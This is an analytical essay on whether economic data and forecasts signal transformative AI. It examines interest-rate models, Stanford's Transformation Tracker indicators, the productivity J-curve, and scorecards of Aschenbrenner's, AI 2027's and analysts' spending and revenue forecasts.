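In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, shows how much the predicted interest rate depends on who would own the AI. In his model, AI takes over human work, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI systems. A household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour. Households that expect this compete to build up capital beforehand.

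In Maresca's model, extra saving raises the interest rate on loans, although it would normally lower it. The return on machines does fall, but a household that lends its money gives up capital that would have earned it a share of the AI labour, so it demands a higher rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 of machinery earns $3 a year and that owning it also brings a claim on future AI labour worth $8. Nobody would lend $100 for less than $11 a year. With two sets of published forecasts for when transformative AI would arrive, the model gives one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% if households weren't competing for shares of AI labour. The households also end up worse off, because they all consume less to save more and none gains a larger share than the others.

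Actual interest rates are far below 10%. That is evidence against the model's combination of beliefs, in which every household expects AI as soon as specialist forecasters do and expects wealth to determine who controls it. It is weaker evidence against either belief alone. The model is also extreme in other ways, since its households start by saving about 80% of economic output.

Maresca reached the opposite result a year later. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a second paper, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may depend more on wages, and they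 save more if they expect AI to reduce those wages. If they expect their consumption to fall by 2% a year, the formula gives a real rate of −1% with an impatience of 1% and a *θ* of 1, however fast the whole economy grows.

This limits how much we can learn from low interest rates. Suppose the second model has a 30% chance of being right. Then even if investors were certain of a transformation, there would be at least a 30% chance of low rates. Observing low rates could therefore reduce the odds that investors are certain by at most a factor of about three.

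### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Another approach is to look for changes in the economy itself rather than in expectations. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an *economic singularity*, a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate rapidly. If machines can easily replace workers, the number of available workers no longer limits output, because companies can add machines instead. More and more income then goes to the owners of the machines.

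Nordhaus proposed six things to look for:

- machines that substitute easily for workers
- faster productivity growth
- a rising *capital share*, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers
- a rising amount of capital for each dollar of output
- a rising share of computers and software in total capital
- more productivity growth that official statistics miss

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near.

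The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a Transformation Tracker that updates this exercise every month. The researchers kept the tests for productivity growth, the capital share and the share of computers and software. They left out substitution and unmeasured productivity because they could not find timely, consistent data. They also left out capital per dollar of output because it could move in either direction. It might rise if companies bought machines before automation raised output, but it would eventually fall as each machine produced more. They then added measures of output, interest rates, energy and supply chains, for a total of twelve indicators. On 1 July 2026 they saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

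| Indicator | Evidence for transformation, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| 10-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |
| Growth of output | Neutral |
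| Growth of output per hour | Neutral |
| Growth of output that extra labour and capital do not explain | Neutral |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |

The two supply-chain measures track the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital, including those who own its suppliers. Suppose a machine sells for $100, of which its maker pays $40 to owners of capital, $30 in wages and $30 for parts. If $20 of the money for parts goes to capital and $10 to wages, capital's share along the whole chain is 60%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human work, and the stock of machines could grow as fast as they could copy themselves. This share would therefore distinguish a transformation from an ordinary boom more clearly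 than most measures. The highest share in any industry is flat and below a peak from earlier this century, while the share in electronics is flat or falling slightly.

To rate an indicator, the Stanford researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how persistent its deviations from that trend are. They then simulate many possible paths for the years since, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level, and compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated values. They count an average at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, but no indicator was that low in July.

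An indicator that was just fluctuating around its 2010 level would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile. We would therefore expect 2.4 of the twelve indicators (12 × 0.2) to reach it by chance, but six did. If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more reaching it by chance would be about 2%.

However, many of the twelve indicators overlap. Output growth and growth in output per hour usually move together, electricity is a large part of energy use, and software appears in two of the measures. If the twelve formed six pairs, and the two indicators in each pair always moved together, the expected number would still be 2.4, but the probability of six or more would rise to about 10%. AI capital spending also affects several indicators at once, because a new data centre adds computing equipment, uses electricity and may push up interest rates. Three of the four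 mild results could therefore partly reflect capital spending that we have already counted.

The two strong results depend on the choice of 2010 as the baseline. As an invented example, suppose a share has risen by half a point a year since the 1990s and stood at 40% in 2010. By 2026 it would be 48%. If the simulated values rarely go above 45%, the indicator would count as strong evidence even though its trend had not changed. The Stanford researchers say both the capital share and the share of software and research are continuing older upward trends. They chose the baseline deliberately because they think a long rise may itself be a sign of gradual automation. That is reasonable, but a trend that began decades ago can't show that something changed with the AI boom. Without these two, four of the remaining ten indicators reached the mild level, compared with an average of two expected by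 chance.

The neutral results are more useful for distinguishing a transformation from an ordinary boom. Either would bring many more computers and much more software into the economy, and the equipment share has only recovered to its level in the early 2000s, just after the internet boom. A transformation would eventually have to push output and productivity growth beyond their historical range, which has not happened.

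### Why productivity may lag behind investment

Flat productivity might mean only that companies are still preparing to use AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites an argument by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and his colleagues Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a technology has uses throughout the economy, companies first have to invest in training and new ways of organising work, which official statistics mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern the three economists call the *productivity J-curve*.

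Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Their company assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and production falls to $9 million. Measured productivity is down 10%, even though the ten are creating something valuable. Two years later the redesign is complete and the 100 employees produce $12 million a year. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return on work that nobody counted.

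Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so a lag of this kind is plausible for AI. But the J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing, so to hide ten percentage points of growth in one year, it would have to increase by about 10% of national output in that year. That would be like moving some 16 million American workers from their usual jobs to reorganising their companies. The J-curve could explain why productivity looks ordinary in the early years of a boom, but it could not hide a transformation that was already under way. A dip in measured productivity also doesn't mean that a rise will follow, since companies that spend time on a useless technology produce the same dip.

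Carl Shulman, a researcher who thinks that AI will probably cause explosive growth, gives a different explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked him why growth had been flat or falling for 50 years if decades of progress in computing were leading up to a transformation. Shulman answered that computers could do only a few kinds of work, so doubling their number has never doubled output. Doubling a country's population should at least double its output once it has built enough extra houses and machines, because people can do every kind of work.

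Shulman gives the example of arithmetic, which people called "computers" were once paid to do. Machines now do billions of times as much calculation as those people did, but this isn't worth billions of times their wages, because people still had to do everything else. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only around 15%, or about a fifth of a doubling. As AI learns to do more kinds of work, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring a full doubling of revenue or more.

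He also argues that there has been too little computing to matter much. By his rough comparison, one of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about as much computation as a human brain, though nobody knows how much a brain really performs. On that basis, adding 10 million H100s in a year would increase the combined computing capacity of the world's 8 billion brains by only about an eighth of 1%. The four hyperscalers' spending on AI servers in 2026, roughly $370 billion, would buy about that many at $37,000 each, and newer chips do more computation for the money.

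Shulman's answer explains why past growth is a poor guide. It also suggests comparing the computer industry's revenue with computing power. If revenue began to double each time computing power doubled, computers would no longer be following the old pattern of diminishing returns. The comparison would have to exclude revenue that rose only because chips were scarce. It would also have to cover the whole industry, since a new company such as Anthropic can grow very fast even in an ordinary boom.

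Wiblin pressed him on whether growth should have picked up at least a little if computers were already halfway to doing everything. In the GATE model, AI that supplied unlimited labour for 5% of all tasks would raise output by about 5%. That gain would roughly double American growth if it were spread over two years, and the Stanford indicators show no increase close to that size. So unless the costs of reorganising are hiding the gains, AI has probably taken over no more than a few per cent of the economy's work. That is compatible with AI's impressive record in programming, because software developers hold only about 1.2% of American jobs.

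## Forecasts and checklists written in advance

Nordhaus proposed his six tests for an economic singularity in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so he can't have chosen them to fit the present boom. People who point to spending or salaries in 2026 have mostly chosen their signs after seeing them surge, which makes the signs look more impressive than they are. Suppose people might treat any of 20 quantities as a sign, such as office rents, chip sales or researchers' pay, and each independently has a 10% chance of surging in an ordinary year. At least one would surge in 88% of ordinary years, compared with 10% for a single quantity named in advance.

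A forecaster also has to set a date, a number and a definition in advance. Otherwise she can avoid admitting a mistake by waiting another year or counting something else. A few people have published forecasts of AI spending and revenue that are precise enough to check, though the definitions still complicate the checking.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he called it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that world investment in AI would be about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. These totals cover all makes of AI chip and the buildings, power and cooling they need. He simply assumed that investment would roughly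 double every year.

Investment has grown faster than Aschenbrenner forecast. Goldman Sachs's baseline for AI capital spending in 2026 is $765 billion, and its broader estimate of AI-related investment is about $1 trillion, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026). Aschenbrenner's forecast was therefore a third to a half too low.

He was too optimistic about revenue. He expected a big technology company to reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI products by about mid-2026. OpenAI's run rate had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and he extended that trend, which he admitted was naive. By late November 2026 OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, having doubled about every seven months. Doubling every six months would have taken it to about $90 billion.

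In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) put the highest AI revenue run rate of any company at $60 billion. In June, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue behind the forecast on every available count and capital spending ahead of it. Claude did much of the research for both, so they are weaker checks than two independent audits would be. The definition of AI revenue is also debatable. Google Cloud's revenue now exceeds $120 billion a year, but that includes a lot of ordinary data storage and office software.

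The two errors together cast some doubt on Aschenbrenner's explanation for the spending. He thought companies would keep building because each round of data centres earned back its cost. Companies have spent more than he expected while earning less, so they seem to have needed less proof of returns than he thought.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people at everything. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), put world spending on AI data centres at $270 billion in 2024, $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

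Dean's figure for 2024, published after the year had ended, is $120 billion higher than Aschenbrenner's. The two probably counted different things, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their levels. Dean forecast that spending would multiply by 2.2 between 2024 and 2026, while Aschenbrenner forecast 3.3. The hyperscalers' total capex is on course to multiply by about 2.9, and the AI part must have grown faster than the rest. Aschenbrenner's forecast was closer, even though he wrote ten months earlier.

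AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, a change that takes eight months in the scenario would take about a year. The score depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, the paper averages within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The paper explains why it uses the less flattering method, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have picked the other one after seeing the results.

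Their revenue forecast was more accurate than most of their others. OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. For 2026, the scenario forecasts a run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company. Anthropic has far exceeded that run rate and was worth a little over $2 trillion in early December. But the authors used OpenAI to grade 2025, and OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion falls slightly short. Because the scenario follows an imaginary company, a grader can pick whichever real one fits best. One reader of the grading complained that the authors had described a close race without naming the leader.

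In spring 2026 two of the authors discussed their record on the blog Second Thoughts. Revenue was by then further ahead of the scenario and valuations were about on trend, but the estimated speed-up that AI gives to AI research had scored only 17%. They said the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, and that the speed-up had since improved at roughly the rate they expected. The speed-up is still the most important number in the scenario, because faster AI research produces the transformation, while revenue mostly helps to pay for the computers.

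Kokotajlo (2026), the lead author, has since brought forward his median date for AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moves it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other developments, he described Anthropic's revenue run rate as still growing tenfold a year, or about 78% a quarter. The company's quarterly revenue grew much faster than that in the second quarter of 2026 and much more slowly in the third.

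### Forecasts of a slowdown

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stock analysts seemed to expect Nvidia's revenue to grow by only 10–20% in 2025, to about $120–130 billion. He expected more than $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue was over $210 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. This is his clearest win over a rival forecast, although the analysts' figures come from his own account.

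Conventional forecasts were still too low. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025), published two months before 2026, forecast global AI capital spending of $571 billion for that year. UBS had just raised its forecast from $500 billion, which Aschenbrenner had predicted more than a year earlier.

People who follow AI closely underestimated the leading AI companies' 2025 revenue but overestimated AI's performance on a programming test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which they forecast the year's results. According to AI Futures Project, they predicted about half the revenue that the companies later reported. They also expected AI to score 88% on the programming test, but the best system reached 81%.

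The main forecast of a stall has not yet been tested. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect capital spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth up to 2030.

| Forecast | What it counts | Result | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: $500 billion in 2026 | World AI investment, including buildings and power | $765 billion to $1 trillion | Roughly; too low |
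| Situational Awareness: $100 billion run rate by mid-2026 | AI products of one big technology company | At most about $60 billion in March | No, because companies define AI revenue differently; probably too high |
| Stock analysts in 2024: Nvidia revenue of $120–130 billion in 2025 | All of Nvidia's sales | Over $210 billion | Yes; far too low |
| Dean: $600 billion in 2026 | World spending on AI data centres | $765 billion to $1 trillion | Roughly; too low |
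| *AI 2027*: $18 billion run rate at the end of 2025 | Leading AI company | About $20 billion, OpenAI | Yes; nearly right |
| *AI 2027*: $55 billion run rate in 2026 | Leading AI company | $81 billion, Anthropic; $50 billion, OpenAI | Only if one fixes the company first |
| *AI 2027*: value of $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Leading AI company | A little over $2 trillion, Anthropic | Yes; slightly too high |
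| UBS: $571 billion in 2026 | World AI capital spending | About $765 billion | Roughly; too low |
| Analysts in Vanguard: $1.1–1.2 trillion a year, 2027–30 | All hyperscaler capex | Not yet known | Not yet |

### Newman's slow and fast paths

A checklist that describes what each outcome would look like can be more useful than a single number. In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to *general AI* that he could defend. He defines general AI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, by 2035 AI has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone or the early internet did. On the fast path, general AI might arrive in about four years, though he struggled to imagine it before the end of 2028.

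Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see this. Most of his public indicators are about ability. On the fast path to AGI, AI gets better at reasoning, including on problems without clear right answers. It handles messy office work, resists attempts to trick it and works independently for hours. Larger models still bring broad gains, and at least one breakthrough arrives each year. He expected major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

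Only one indicator is directly about investment, and none is about employment. The table also includes what he wrote elsewhere in the post about customers and jobs.

| Subject | Fast path | Slow path | Which path late 2026 favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI data centres | Keeps growing geometrically | May pull back for a time | Fast; growth has risen every year since 2023 |
| Demand for AI that does long tasks | Users find the wait and the cost worthwhile | AI agents mostly disappoint | Fast; sales have grown enormously |
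| Use beyond early adopters | AI fits into a workplace as a new employee would | Uneven, as with the early internet | Unclear; sales are high, but productivity growth is ordinary |
| Jobs | General AI could replace nearly all workers | AI disrupts some job markets by 2035 | Neither yet; losses in a few occupations would fit both |

Opinion about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, changed quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed them as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later was calling them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. This shift is much better evidence for the fast path than the spending is. Newman wrote only that the slow path *may* include a pullback, so continued growth in spending can't rule out the slow path. He also gave no growth rate,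 and even 10% a year is geometric growth.

### Looking inside AI companies

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, would look for early signs inside the AI companies. A company could use its best system for its own research and sell the public something weaker. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, summarise the indicators she proposed in an interview with 80,000 Hours:

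- how much AI raises productivity inside AI companies
- the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed
- how much authority over important decisions companies give to AI
- controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI
- the record of a panel of 100 to 200 forecasters, who predict, for example, whether companies will report hiring more slowly because of AI

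Anthropic says Claude writes 90% of the contributions to the company's code, but this covers only half of the second indicator. If people still check every change, review limits how fast the work can go. Trials of whether AI speeds up programming are inconclusive. METR's first, in 2025, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. A later one suggested that AI sped programmers up, but its method had problems.

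These measures would be more informative than capex because they are closer to the process that would cause a transformation and don't depend on investors' mood. But Cotra set no thresholds in the interview, and the companies hold most of the data. She suggested that they could report to an outside body that publishes only an industry-wide figure, though with so few companies, people could probably guess whose numbers were whose.

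### Azhar's five gauges

In September 2025, Azeem Azhar launched a dashboard for detecting a bubble, which Nolan (2025) describes in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*. It has five gauges that each show green, amber or red. Azhar calls it a boom if no more than one gauge is red, while two reds mean caution and three or more mean a bubble.

| Gauge | What it tracks | November 2025 |
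|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | The burden of AI investment on the economy | Green, worsening |
| Industry strain | AI revenue compared with investment | Red |
| Revenue momentum | Growth of AI revenue | Green, worsening |
| Valuation heat | Share prices compared with profits | Amber, worsening |
| Funding quality | How safely companies finance their building | Amber, worsening |

AI revenue then covered about one-sixth of the industry's investment. But the gauge turned red partly because Azhar had switched from projected revenue for 2025 to actual revenue over the previous 12 months, which is much lower in a fast-growing industry. The change may well be an improvement, but he made it after the dashboard had started.

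That reading is now over a year old, and both the hyperscalers' cash flow and Anthropic's growth have weakened since. A second or third gauge turning red would be unsurprising, but these would not be separate warnings. Slower revenue growth widens the gap between revenue and investment and makes lenders more nervous, so it could turn three gauges red by itself.

Azhar tested the framework on past booms and busts, but history offers few comparable ones. If he had five, three of which ended badly, a gauge that measured nothing useful would still have a one-in-ten chance of having a threshold that perfectly separated those three from the other two. With five such gauges, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. With 20 booms, half of which ended badly, the chance for any one gauge would be less than one in 100,000. Goldfarb and Kirsch had a much better basis for their bubble criteria,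 with 58 cases. Azhar's thresholds are best treated as a sensible summary of financial risk, and the difference between two red gauges and three shouldn't carry much weight.

Nor would three reds count against a transformation, since industry strain should be high early on in that case too.

### What a correct spending forecast shows

A correct forecast supports the view behind it only if the result was less likely under rival views. As an invented example, suppose three people estimated in June 2024 the chance that AI investment would reach $500 billion in 2026. The one who expected a transformation said 70%, the one who expected an ordinary boom said 35%, and the one who expected a stall said 5%. If it did reach $500 billion, that would favour transformation over a stall by 14 to 1, but over an ordinary boom by only 2 to 1.

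Even 2 to 1 may be too high. Aschenbrenner defended his figures by noting that the chipmaker AMD had forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which implied over $700 billion of total AI spending. He added that AMD was surely much less convinced than he was that general AI was coming. AMD's forecast made his numbers more believable, but it also meant that one could expect such spending without expecting general AI. His historical precedents for spending $1 trillion a year included British railways and the telecoms boom, neither of which led to a transformation. Dean derived his spending figures largely from how fast suppliers could expand chip packaging and memory production, and described that part of his work as relatively independent of the *AI 2027* scenario. If his figures prove right, they will therefore be evidence that he understood the supply chain well.

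Forecasts of AI's abilities overlap almost as much. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic, predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and will have taken many jobs only in a few fields. One *AI 2027* co-author replied that he agreed with most of these predictions in the median case. Newman first wrote on Second Thoughts that the predictions of people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower progress do not diverge until very capable general AI arrives. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there would be useful evidence before then, and Newman softened his claim to "do not diverge much". Lifland also worried that people would miss the evidence because it might not be conclusive.

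AI spending should be a better test of the forecasts in 2030 than in 2028, when they are still close together. For 2028, Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of 1.4% of world output, or roughly $1.7 trillion, against Aschenbrenner's $2 trillion. For 2030, Aschenbrenner forecast $8 trillion, about 6% of world output, while UBS forecasts $1.3 trillion and S&P Global (2026) expects suppliers of AI infrastructure to earn $1.2 trillion. Even if spending reached only $4 trillion, the conventional forecasts would be badly wrong.

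Analysts will revise those forecasts long before then, as UBS has already done. If they raise their estimates a little every few months, the consensus at the end of 2029 could be close to whatever companies spend in 2030, and the result would look expected. A fair test would use the figures analysts had published by 2026.
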